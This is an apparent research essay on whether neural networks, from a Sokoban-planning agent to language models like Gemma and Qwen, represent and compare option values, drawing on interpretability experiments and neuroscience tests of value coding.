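Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, returned to the same network and examined its channels and weights directly. They found that 59 of its 96 channels carry the plan, and named them path channels. Most of these each represent a single direction. If a "box down" channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box down from that square when one is there. A route is a chain of active squares that switches channels wherever the route turns.

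Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves 10 to 50. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the first box will go right and the second down. The short-term channel for "right" is active at that square and suppresses the short-term channel for "down", while a long-term channel stores the later push. Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and the stored push moves into the short-term channel for "down".

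The researchers tested whether the path channels hold the plan by erasing the channels' memory. At every step, they replaced the activations in a group of channels with those the network would produce if it had seen only the previous observation. This removes anything the channels have built up over a longer time but leaves their immediate response to the board. The table shows how much the solve rate fell on medium-difficulty levels.

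| Channels ablated | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The comparison between the two groups of 37 matters most because it rules out the number of channels as the explanation. The other channels still matter somewhat, and some of the 21 that the researchers could not label seem to help on difficult levels.

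They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. Edits to the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on the 2024 probe. The margins of error overlap, so this is at most a small improvement. Both rates also use a lenient criterion, which counts an attempt as a success if any of the alternative actions could be produced. When the 2024 study averaged over the alternatives instead, the probe's rate was 49.3%. The result shows that the channels affect the agent's actions, but a channel that encoded only an intended move and no value would pass the same test.

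### How a path grows and how it dies

A path begins as short segments. The weights that read the board activate squares just ahead of a box and squares leading up to a target. Other weights then extend each segment one square at a time. The weights for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight. Walls and targets add negative activity, which stops the growth.

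Negative activity also removes failed paths. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in a 20 by 20 level. A path growing backwards from the target reached a fork and went straight on instead of turning. It later turned at a wall and then ran into another wall. The activity there became strongly negative, and the weights that normally extend a path carried the negative activity back towards the fork. The straight branch weakened, and the other branch took over and eventually joined the path growing from the box.

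When the researchers forced the activity at the second wall to be positive, the network's planned path went through the wall. They repeated this test in 512 levels, choosing moments when a square in the plan had lost more than half its activity just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in short-term ones. The researchers suggest that the second figure is lower because short-term channels also receive negative activity from the competition between directions that the network uses to select a path.

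### Two equal paths

Directions compete separately at each square. On average, each short-term box channel has positive weights to itself and negative weights to the channels for other directions. If "down" and "right" are both active at a square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one gains. Modellers proposed this kind of mutual inhibition for the brain, but here training produced it. Long-term channels don't take part in the competition, so a plan for later can persist at a square where another direction is winning.

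To observe a selection, the researchers built a level with two equally good paths from a box to a target, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. By the second pass, parts of both paths were visible, and "down" and "right" were about equally active at the box's square. Both paths kept growing, and by the sixth pass, at the end of the agent's second step, the network had selected "down" at the box's square. The rest of the plan kept growing until the eighth pass, so the network apparently chose the first push before it finished planning the route.

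The paths were equally good, and the researchers trace the network's choice between them to its weights. The "down" channel reinforces itself slightly more than the "right" channel does, which gives it a small advantage. This bias alone isn't evidence against value comparison, since a monkey that compares juices can also favour one side of the screen.

They then set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero and ran the level again. Both paths stayed active, as expected in a circuit that has lost its mutual inhibition. This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers removed only the connections between the competing channels, whereas Battista and colleagues had cut all the recurrent connections in their networks at once.

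However, the demonstration covers only one constructed level, and it measures the plan rather than the agent's final move. The agent might still have acted normally, because the downstream channels that pick out its next move also receive negative input from competing directions. This second competition could have selected a direction even if the first did not.

The network can also select between paths without a single number for each whole path. It selects a direction at each square, so the choice between paths depends on the direction it selects at the squares where they diverge. If paths have offer values, the place to look for them is the activity at those squares.

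### Are the competing signals values?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that activity in path channels works much like a value function, because its strength determines which branch the network keeps. Each activation belongs to a square and a direction, so the closest standard term is action value, the expected reward of pushing a box in that direction from that square. If the network is comparing values, the activity should rise and fall with the reward that a path would bring.

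The network's activity along a path reflects the path's value to some extent. A path that ends at a wall brings no reward, and the network lowers the activity along that path all the way back to the fork. The activity therefore separates paths that work from paths that have already failed.

Among paths that work, the activity does not seem to follow reward. The network loses 0.1 points per step, so a longer path should have a lower value. The researchers tested this in a level with two paths from the box to the target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They started the network with both paths already drawn except for the last two squares of each. The network completed both and chose the longer one, although its six extra pushes lose 0.6 points in step penalties alone. When the researchers left three squares missing from the long path and two from the short one, the network chose the short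 path.

The longer path won the first test because it reached the target with stronger activity, which the researchers attribute to the weights for straight growth. Suppose, for illustration, that each straight extension passes on 90% of the activity and each turn passes on 60%. Regardless of how many squares are already drawn, a path that needs two more straight squares arrives with 81% of its strength, and a path that needs one straight square and one turn arrives with 54%.

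In ordinary play, the network builds each path from nothing, one square at a time, so the shorter path usually connects first and is selected. Someone who saw only the agent's choices would conclude that it penalizes longer paths. Distinguishing the effect of a path's length from the effect of how close it is to completion required an artificial starting state.

The researchers write that the activity does not capture path length at all, which is probably a little too strong. On boards of up to 40 by 40 squares, much larger than those used in training, they found that activity fades as a path grows and dies out after 10 to 15 squares. This puts distant targets at a disadvantage, and in a regression the fading could look like a penalty per step. But when the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the activity travelled further and the network solved levels it had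 failed before, so the fading looks more like a limit on how far the signal can travel than a penalty per step.

Another signal in the network may account for path length. The output that predicts future reward has to include the step penalties, and the researchers suspect that it does so by counting the active squares in the path channels. This output estimates state value but does not choose the moves. A probe could therefore find state value in this network without finding anything that the competition between paths depends on.

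Sokoban gives the same reward for every box on every target, so the agent never faces a choice like one drop of a good juice or three drops of a worse one. This limits what we can conclude about value comparison. Training an agent on targets with different payoffs would be more informative. If the agent chose a distant target worth 3 points over a nearby one worth 1, and the activity for the path to the distant target grew with its payoff, that would be much stronger evidence that the path channels carry values.

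### A learned optimizer or a race?

Taufeeque and colleagues make the larger claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer, an optimizer that itself arose through training. *Risks from Learned Optimization* introduced the idea in 2019 without a clear example. As evidence, Taufeeque and colleagues point to the planning process inside the network and to what they call its learned value function. They say this function differs harmlessly from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for each step.

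The process can reasonably be called a search. The network generates several candidate paths, extends them according to the rules of the game, abandons those that fail and keeps one. The interventions show that these steps affect the plan and the agent's moves. The 2024 conclusion that the network does not hold several plans at once was evidently wrong, at least for the two-path level.

The value function is the less well-supported half of the claim. The 2019 definition requires an internal objective for scoring candidates. In this network, the only known score is the activity that also stores the path. That activity depends on whether the path is blocked, how soon it connects, how straight its last squares are and which way it points. The score is not arbitrary, because connecting a box to a target earns reward. But training could have produced a process that favours early connections without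 any part of the network representing how good a connection is.

A race between candidates, like the one Monteiro and colleagues proposed for starlings, describes this better. In the Sokoban network, unlike in the starlings' race, a blocked path drops out and the leading path suppresses the others. An option's speed in the starlings' race depended on how profitable it was, whereas a path's speed in the network depends mostly on how many squares are missing, which matches profit only because short paths are usually better. So the network has a step whose output depends on which of two signals is larger, but those signals are poor candidates for offer values.

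A network can be called an optimizer even if it never compares solutions. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a forum post about an earlier project at FAR.AI, the organisation behind the Sokoban work, describes a network that solves mazes by marking every dead end until only the solution remains. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that it can pursue only a very limited range of goals. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one path to find and the network never has to compare solutions.

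The researchers have described the network in different ways. FAR.AI's post *Pacing outside the box* already presented the Sokoban agent as a clear-cut mesa-optimizer when the researchers doubted, in their 2024 paper, that it searched. The 2025 title included the term "value function", but the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 is called *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for their conference talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues still call the agent a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", but say they can identify only "sort of a value function", which seems about right.

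Much of the agent's behaviour also remains unexplained. It sometimes works on one box, switches to another and then returns to the first, and the competition between directions doesn't explain when it switches. Moving the agent by one square can change which plan it selects, even when the move doesn't affect which plan is best. A comparison of values should not be so sensitive to irrelevant details, although noise or unidentified shortcuts could disturb it.

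### Other training runs and later agents

The selection weights appear early in training. To track them, Taufeeque and colleagues calculated

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and "cross" is the average weight to other directions. The result rose from −1 to +1 within the first 19 million steps, less than 1% of training. This shows that the weights had the right signs by then, not that the competition was strong. Weights of 0.5 and −0.2, roughly the final values, give +1, but so would 0.05 and −0.02. The weights continued to grow long afterwards.

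The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting points. All of them developed short-term and long-term path channels and the weights that extend paths. Most also had the pattern expected of a winner-take-all competition, with positive weights within a direction and negative or weaker positive weights between directions. This makes it unlikely that the first network was a fluke. But weaker positive weights would not suppress a rival, and inspecting the weights is a less demanding test than repeating the two-path experiment. These results also leave open whether a network of a different design would select paths this way.

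Later work has so far shown more about how plans grow than about how the network selects one. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained related Sokoban agents that make only one pass per move, and applied the probes of Bush and colleagues to two of them. At first, the probes recovered more of the coming moves from the four-layer agent than from the two-layer one. The two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves, and both ended up with almost the same performance. The plan therefore seems to keep growing while the agent acts, even with only one pass per move.

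Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it formed plans, without showing them the findings Bush and colleagues had published. On average, the teams recovered 75.8% of those findings. They were good at finding activations that predicted future moves but weaker at using those activations to change the network's behavior. They also missed that the network's plans grow from both ends.

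## Do language models represent the value of each option?

A language model receives its options as text, without an input reserved for juice A or a grid of squares showing where a path runs. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for every token in each of several dozen layers. Information passes between tokens through attention, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. If a prompt offers two tasks, the activations on the words of the first cannot depend on the second, so they are menu-invariant by construction. A comparison can only begin on the words of the second option or on the tokens that follow it.

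### Fitting utilities to choices

As with monkeys, researchers infer a model's values from its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B" and were given each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between the outcomes.

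They then gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ, which makes the probability of choosing x over y

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the same function as in the monkeys' choice curves. If two outcomes have means of 1.0 and 0.4 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, the model should choose the first 73% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the means and standard deviations that best reproduce all the choices. Adding 10 to every mean changes no prediction, so a utility of zero does not mean that an outcome is worthless.

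Utilities fit a model's choices poorly if the choices often form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose between each pair of outcomes by a single coin toss, a quarter of all trios would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

A utility model that fits a language model's choices well describes only its outputs. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives a reason for caution specific to language models. A language model assigns each possible next token a score, called a logit, and picks a token at random with probabilities that depend on the scores. This rule is mathematically identical to a standard economic model in which a chooser adds random noise to the utility of each option. Every language model therefore fits the formula on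 any single menu, even if it answers from a memorised list. But the logit is a score for the answer "A" on that menu, and the same outcome could score differently against another alternative. The rule doesn't guarantee consistency across menus, so observing it is a real finding.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations for that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. But a probe could succeed even if the activations only distinguished parrots from wars, because it can learn from the choices that parrots score well and wars score badly.

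### A direction that predicts which task a model picks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tried to separate value from content. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real users' requests, competition maths problems and requests for help with something harmful. After fitting a utility to each task, the researchers showed the model one task on its own and recorded the activations at the token that marks the end of the user's message. They trained a linear probe to predict the utility from these activations.

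On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen, explaining about 75% and 89% of the variance. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training data, the correlations on that topic were still 0.834 and 0.872. The model saw one task at a time, so these activations cannot contain the result of a comparison with another task. Unlike Kirin's probe, this one has no second option to subtract.

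The researchers also trained a probe on a text encoder, a network that summarises a passage's content as numbers, to see how much the content of the tasks could explain. This probe predicted the utilities less well, and the gap widened on new topics. That is some evidence that the original probe detected more than task content, but the encoder has only 8 billion parameters, so the larger models may represent the same content in more useful detail.

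A more informative test changes the preference and keeps the task the same, as the satiety experiment did with the monkeys' drinks. Gilg and colleagues wrote a ten-sentence biography for the model to adopt and varied one sentence to make the character either fascinated or bored by a subject. When they compared the two versions, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. Both versions mention the subject, so a probe that detected only topic overlap would not have produced this result.

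In a more drastic test, the researchers told the model to play a character who enjoys cruelty. They took 500 harmful tasks, wrote a harmless version of each, and supplied replies that carried the tasks out. At the end of the reply, the probe normally scored the harmless version higher by 4.52. Under the cruel persona, it scored the harmful version higher by 1.15. On the same conversations, the text encoder still scored the harmless versions higher, but its margin fell from 3.23 to 1.01.

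This reversal is hard to explain if the probe tracks only the content of the task. It is weaker evidence that the probe tracks an offer value, because by the end of a reply the model is no longer facing an offer. At the end of the user's message, when the task is still only a request, the gap shrank towards zero in both models but did not reverse. In Qwen, it did not reverse at the end of the reply either. The probe also separates true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma, so its direction may represent something broader than how much the model favours a task.

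### Raising one option and lowering the other

The words of each option occupy known positions in a prompt, so an experimenter can directly raise the value signal for one option and lower it for the other. Electric current in a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex can't be this selective, because it can't target only the cells that encode the value of one juice. In layer 23 of Gemma, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations on one task's words and subtracted it from the activations on the other's. The largest change they reported was 6% of the average size of the activations.

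At that strength, Gemma chose the favoured task about 99% of the time across 150 pairs, and about 1% of the time with the signs reversed. These two figures are nearly the same measurement, because the researchers ran every pair in both orders. A random direction of the same size had no effect. A push towards the answer "A" could not explain the result, because the effect held with the task in either position.

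The same direction also worked when Gemma played six different characters, changing how often it chose the favoured task from about 5% to 95% on average. Even the cruel persona chose the harmless task when the researchers favoured it, so the direction does not simply make the model obey its persona. The direction might still act as a marker that makes a task more prominent, and the researchers do not claim to have ruled this out.

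Smaller pushes would help to tell a value from a marker, because a push strong enough to settle nearly every pair cannot reveal a sideways shift in the choice curve. If a push adds 0.5 to a task's utility, and the combined standard deviation is 1, a task that was tied with its rival should go from 50% to 69% of choices, and one that was 2 units behind should go only from 2% to 7%. The stimulation studies in monkeys looked for this kind of shift.

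Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the direction strongly enough made Gemma avoid the steered task entirely, but adding it barely helped that task. When at least one task was harmful, steering worked about equally well in both directions. The researchers suggest that harmless tasks already sit near the top of the scale. The results under the cruel persona, which values harmless tasks less, fit this explanation, because adding the direction to one harmless task under that persona raised its share above 70%.

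Gemma therefore carries a signal on the words of each option that can decide the choice. This signal is the closest known counterpart in a language model to an offer value cell. It is less clear whether Gemma normally relies on this direction. When the researchers removed the direction from every token, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same, even at layer 23. Removing random directions changed more choices, up to a quarter of them. A new probe trained after the removal predicted utilities on familiar topics almost as well as the original probe, but unlike the original, it did not generalise to new topics.

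Several signals may support the choice in parallel, as Gardner and colleagues proposed for rats. Or removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter, as Gilg and colleagues acknowledge. A strong push can also move a signal beyond its usual range, where it can control choices it would normally influence only a little.

Steering failed in Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs, steering at the best of six layers moved choices by 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, and much stronger steering did little better. Yet utilities were easier to read from Qwen's activations than from Gemma's. The researchers note that Qwen routes each token through a few of its many subnetworks, which may weaken this kind of steering. The evidence that Qwen uses such a signal is so far only correlational.

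### From the options to the choice

Gilg and colleagues also looked for where the choice appears. They ran pairs of tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end-of-message token from one run into the other. If Gemma had preferred the task in position B in the first run, it would then tend to pick either whatever was now in position B or the task that had been there. Copying all the layers at once reversed Gemma's choice in 57% of cases. Copying a single layer reversed more than half of choices when that layer was between 28 and 34, but almost none when it was before 25 or after 34.

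Steering the model's activations on the words of the tasks worked best between layers 17 and 26. So the signals on the options matter first, and the choice becomes available at the end of the message a few layers later. Recordings from mice show a similar order, as do the trained networks of Battista and colleagues.

To find out what the end-of-message token carries, the researchers varied what the two runs had in common.

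| Change between the two runs | Choices reversed |
|---|---|
| Only the order of the tasks | 84% |
| Order, and labels changed from letters to numbers | 75% |
| Order, and both tasks replaced with unrelated ones | 31% |

The last row must come from a signal for position, because the preferred task is no longer there to choose. The difference between the first and last rows suggests that the token also carries the identity of the preferred task. (The 84% is higher than the earlier 57% because this follow-up used a different set of 200 cases.)

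Both signals are forms of choice identity. Neither needs to reflect how good the chosen task is, and these experiments do not test whether a chosen-value signal also exists. Testing for one would require prompts with two tasks, a probe for the utility of the task Gemma picks, and task pairs that separate this utility from the task's identity. The step that turns two option signals into one choice presumably happens around the layers where steering stops working and copying starts working, but the experiments do not show which connections carry it out.

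### A value that belongs to the situation

Some work on "value" in language models concerns a different quantity. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, define the value of a partly written answer as

V(s) = the expected reward if the model continues from s

where the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained a small nonlinear probe to predict this from one layer's activations, then discarded the inputs to which the probe gave the least weight. The predictions held up with fewer than 1% of the units, which the researchers call value neurons.

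A state value is the model's expected chance of success, averaged over the methods it might choose. Suppose a model can solve a problem by one method that works 90% of the time or another that works 50% of the time, and it picks the better method on 80% of attempts. The state value is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. A unit that carries this number indicates that the problem is fairly easy for the model, but not which method is better or even that there are two. Comparing the methods would require their separate success rates, 0.9 and 0.5.

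Xu and colleagues tested whether the units matter by setting the top 1% in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero, then giving the model a set of maths problems. The intact model solved 75.2%. The table shows accuracy after zeroing the value neurons, the same number of random units, or units chosen by Wanda, a standard method for finding parts of a network that matter for its output.

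| Layer | Value neurons | Random units | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

The units plainly matter, but zeroing them does more damage than the loss of a value estimate should cause. An agent that has lost its estimate of success should become worse at judging when to try another approach, but it should still be able to do maths. The fall to 1.2% suggests that the units also had other functions.

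Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. They note that a probe trained on different sample answers might select different units, and that the selected units may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. This possible overlap is a serious concern because removing very large activations could disrupt a network regardless of what they represent.

As evidence that zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 does not cause a general breakdown, the researchers report that it barely affected factual recall, with changes of +3.6 and −3.0 percentage points on two tests. But factual answers are much shorter than worked solutions, so they have fewer tokens at which to go wrong. If the damage added a 0.2% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, a 5-token answer would avoid one 99% of the time, and a 500-token answer only 37% of the time. It would be fairer to compare tests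 with answers of similar length.

The units also predict success only moderately well before the model starts to answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, a question the model went on to answer correctly scored higher than one it got wrong about 67% of the time. Using question length alone as the score gave 62%.

### Steering a state value does not change the choice

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) tested a state value and a possible offer value in the same way. They had Qwen3-8B process conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and learns from feedback whether each attempt succeeded. They subtracted the average activations before the player satisfied the rule from the average after, and called the resulting direction the value axis. On maths problems, the model was less likely to stop and correct itself when steered towards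 high value and more likely to when steered towards low value. The direction seems to reflect confidence that the current approach will work.

The researchers then trained 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word, such as "dolphin", from a list. After training, the copies picked their word 88% of the time. When the word appeared in the model's own answer, it had the highest score on the value axis among the options in 36% of trials, up from 21%. In a smaller test with ten of these models, the word's score in the user's list hardly changed. If the axis carried offer values, the change should have appeared in the list.

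Steering led to the same conclusion. When the researchers pushed a word in the list along the value axis, the original model did not choose it more often. They built a second direction from the same game by contrasting paragraphs written after the first positive feedback with the paragraph that received it. Pushing a word along this "boundary" axis raised its share of choices from 37.7% to 44.1%. This is a small effect on ten words, and far weaker than the one in Gemma. Still, one model can evidently contain one direction that represents how well things are going and another that affects which option it chooses.

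### Looking for the comparison itself

Several studies from 2026 try to trace free choices through a model, but none has isolated the step that compares values. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, told Gemma-2-9B to pick 1, 2 or 3 and to maximise its points, but attached a described pain to option 3 or a described pleasure to option 2. Bianco and Shiller could distinguish pain from pleasure perfectly using the activations, although a count of the words in the prompt already carried much of this information. Steering at the last token raised the model's preference for 2 over 3 from about 78% to 90% in one direction and lowered it to 42% in the other.

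Attention heads are the parallel units that move information between tokens, and no single head accounted for the effect. The study covered only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, so the comparison may happen in a later layer. The researchers steered at the final token instead of on the words of an option, so they may have affected the response directly.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied choices between sooner and later rewards in a small Qwen model. Their methods identified the same attention layer as important, and a clear preference for "sooner" or "later" emerged at the tokens between the user's message and the model's reply, close to where Gilg and colleagues found the choice in Gemma. But on prompts that set a deadline, changing the later reward from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost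 no difference, and the model mostly chose according to the position of the options. A fivefold difference in reward should affect a choice based on comparing values, so the preference signal in this model may depend little on value.

*When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) studies a choice between options of equal worth. Huang and Liu asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30, and the model strongly favoured 17. On one prompt, changing one unit's activation just before the answer turned 17 into 15, and they traced part of this change through later attention heads to the second digit. They say the complete circuit behind the preference for 17 remains unknown.

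The most suggestive lead comes from multiple-choice questions. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes "decision heads" that attend from the last token to the contents of the options and pass on the identity of the one they attend to. These questions ask for an answer and not a preference, but the same machinery could compare values. An attention head gives each earlier token i a score s_i and a weight

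weight_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_k)

An attention head's weights add up to 1, so a higher score for one option takes weight away from the others. If a head attended to only two options and scored them 3 and 2, their weights would be 73% and 27%. With scores of 3 and 1, the weights would be 88% and 12%. If a head's scores followed the offer values and it copied the identity of the options it attended to, it would compare the options without units that inhibit one another.

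Nobody has shown that Gemma chooses between tasks this way, but researchers could test it by repeating the steering experiment while holding the attention weights of the end-of-message token at their original values. If steering no longer changed the choice, the weights would be part of the comparison. If steering still changed the choice, the heads would be passing on information about both tasks for a later stage to compare.

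## Which tests carry over from brains to trained networks?

Before borrowing tests from neuroscience, we should ask how well its methods work on a machine whose design is known. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried these methods on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started three video games, then analysed the activity as if it came from a brain.

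"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied neuroscience methods to a chip running video games. The results resembled neuroscience findings but explained very little about the chip. Disabling any one of 186 transistors stopped exactly one game from starting, as if the chip had "Donkey Kong transistors". But the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which one game may need at start-up and another may not. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. A clustering method found several types of transistor in a chip that has only one.

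This is the main objection to using a neuroscientist's tools to look for value signals in a trained network. More data would not answer it, because Jonas and Kording already had a complete recording and a complete wiring diagram.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" notes that damage is easier to interpret when the experimenter controls which computation the chip is running. It also notes that a search goes better with a hypothesis. Knowing that chips contain adders, for example, would have made it possible to look for adders. The two-juice task comes close to meeting both conditions. Little changes between trials except the offers, and the theory gives the search specific targets, namely one quantity per option and a step that compares them. So the objection counts more against open-ended exploration than against a search for one mechanism.

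A search for value comparison can seem to succeed when the network is doing something else. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and several different algorithms matched its internal states, even under intervention. A network could likewise pass a test for value comparison and also fit a description that does not involve values. The tests worth running are therefore those for which the rival descriptions predict different results.

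Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists should try their tools on artificial networks first, because they can observe and manipulate those networks perfectly. The simplest test of this kind can be worked out by hand.

### Two agents with the same choices

Suppose a drop of juice A is worth 3, a drop of B is worth 1 and a drop of C is worth 2. Two agents have learned the four menus in the table.

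The scoring agent has one unit for each juice, and the unit's activity equals the value of that juice on offer. The units suppress one another until only the most active one is still active, and the agent takes that unit's juice. The menu agent has one unit for each menu, with an activity of 1 when that menu appears and 0 otherwise. Each unit contributes one vote for a juice, and the agent takes the juice with the most votes.

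| Menu | Scoring agent's units (A, B, C) | Menu agent's units | Choice of both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A against 2B | 3, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | A |
| 1A against 4B | 3, 4, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | B |
| 1C against 1B | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | C |
| 1C against 4B | 0, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | B |

An experimenter cannot distinguish the agents by any choice they make from these menus. The six tests that follow run roughly from easiest to most demanding. The later ones build on the earlier ones because an experimenter has to find an option's signal before changing it.

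### A graded signal for every option

In this test, the experimenter trains a linear probe for each option's value, then applies it to new menus. The menus on which the network rejects the option matter most, because a signal for choice identity or chosen value carries little information about a rejected option's value. If the probe predicts the option's value on these menus too, the network must carry more than those signals or a state value. This result is also evidence against a satisficer, which would stop at the first acceptable option without valuing the next.

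The menu agent shows how the test can mislead. A probe that weights the agent's four units by 2, 4, 1 and 4 gives the correct value of B on every trained menu, although the agent assigns no values. A linear probe can fit any set of numbers when a network has as many independent units as there are menus. On a new menu of 1A against 3B, none of the menu agent's units is active and the probe gives 0, while the scoring agent's B unit is at 3. The test therefore needs new menus with both new quantities and new pairings, along with the usual controls for drift and for what a probe can decode from the input alone.

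Even when a network passes a test fairly, the result shows only that the information is present. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe an example from human vision in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers could read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object.

### Menu invariance and a common scale

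Next, the experimenter trains the probe for A on menus that pair A with one alternative and tests it on menus that pair A with another. In the scoring agent, the A unit is at 3 whether the alternative is two drops of B or four. In the menu agent, those two menus activate different units, so a probe trained on one fails on the other. If the probe still works, this rules out a network that only stores a list of menus, as well as signals that already express a preference, such as the difference between the two offers.

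If a network compares options on a common scale, options of equal worth should influence the comparison equally. For example, two drops of A and three drops of C, both worth 6, should have the same influence. The experimenter should measure this influence after the connections that lead into the comparison, not before. Orbitofrontal cells that adapt to each juice's range would fail the test if judged by their firing alone, even though the monkeys' exchange rates between juices stayed the same.

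A test's result can also depend on when researchers measure activity and how they sort it. *Transforming absolute value to categorical choice in primate superior colliculus* describes recordings from monkeys that chose among several items on a screen. Just after a monkey looked at a new item, activity for an item of a given value varied with the menu. In the last 300 milliseconds before the reward, activity for items the monkey was not choosing no longer varied with the menu. But when the researchers sorted the activity by value alone, ignoring the monkey's choices, it seemed to vary with the menu in both periods.

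Averaging over chosen and rejected options can produce this effect by itself, because each option is chosen more often when the menu is shorter. Suppose a unit's activity is 10 when its option is chosen and 4 when it is rejected. With three equally good options, the average is 6. With two, it is 7, although neither level has changed. The experimenter should therefore compare activity across menu sizes separately for chosen and rejected options.

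In a language model, the first option passes the test automatically, so only later options are a real test. A failure also doesn't rule out comparison. The units in Balasubramani and colleagues' networks responded to both gambles from the first layer on, but the networks still chose mostly by value.

### Offer signals before outcome signals

If a network compares values, the signals for the options should take effect before the signal for the choice does. Finding this order would be evidence that the network doesn't choose an option first and represent the values afterwards.

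Finding where a probe can first read each quantity does not measure this well in a network. In the scoring agent, B wins exactly when its unit is more active than the other two combined, so a linear probe can read the choice from the value units before any competition has taken place. A linear probe can also do this with the menu agent's units.

When two offers are nearly equal, a monkey sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, so neuroscientists can look for activity that differs between the two choices while the offers stay the same. This test doesn't work on a network without noise, because it always makes the same choice given the same offers.

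Interventions are a better guide than probe accuracy to where a network uses a signal. In Gemma, interventions located the signals for the tasks a few layers before the choice. Gilg and colleagues could read preferences best at layer 32, but steering had its largest effect at layer 23. The choice also stayed readable beyond layer 35, where changing it no longer affected the answer, so a signal can remain in a network long after the network has used it.

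As with the recordings from mice, the order in which the signals appear does not by itself show where the comparison happened. In a network, the experimenter can block the other routes to check whether the result came from elsewhere.

### Shifting the indifference point by a predicted amount

Here the experimenter changes the signal for one option by a known amount and measures the choice curve again. If the network compares values, the size of the change predicts the new point of indifference. In the scoring agent, adding δ to the signal for A makes the agent indifferent when

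q_B = 3q_A + δ

When δ is 1, one drop of A matches four drops of B, and two drops of A match seven. Multiplying the signal by 4/3 also makes one drop of A match four of B, but two drops then match eight. The experimenter should state in advance which pattern they expect.

The menu agent shows why the amount matters. Suppose the experimenter pushes its units along the direction of the probe for B, whose weights were 2, 4, 1 and 4. On the menu of 1A against 2B, a push of c times that direction gives 1 + 2c votes for A and 8c votes for B. The agent switches to B once c exceeds 1/6, which would pass a test that checked only the direction of the effect. But by then the push has raised the probe's reading for B by 37/6, or about 6.2, while the scoring agent switches after a rise of just over 1. Pushing along the direction for A, with weights of 3, 3, 0 and 0, never makes the menu agent switch from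 B to A on the menu of 1A against 4B, because it adds the same number of votes to both sides.

If a signal passes this test, it does more than accompany the choice. The intervention could still be pushing the response directly, because adding δ to the output for A would shift the curve in the same way. Swapping the positions or labels of the options rules that out, as it did in Gemma.

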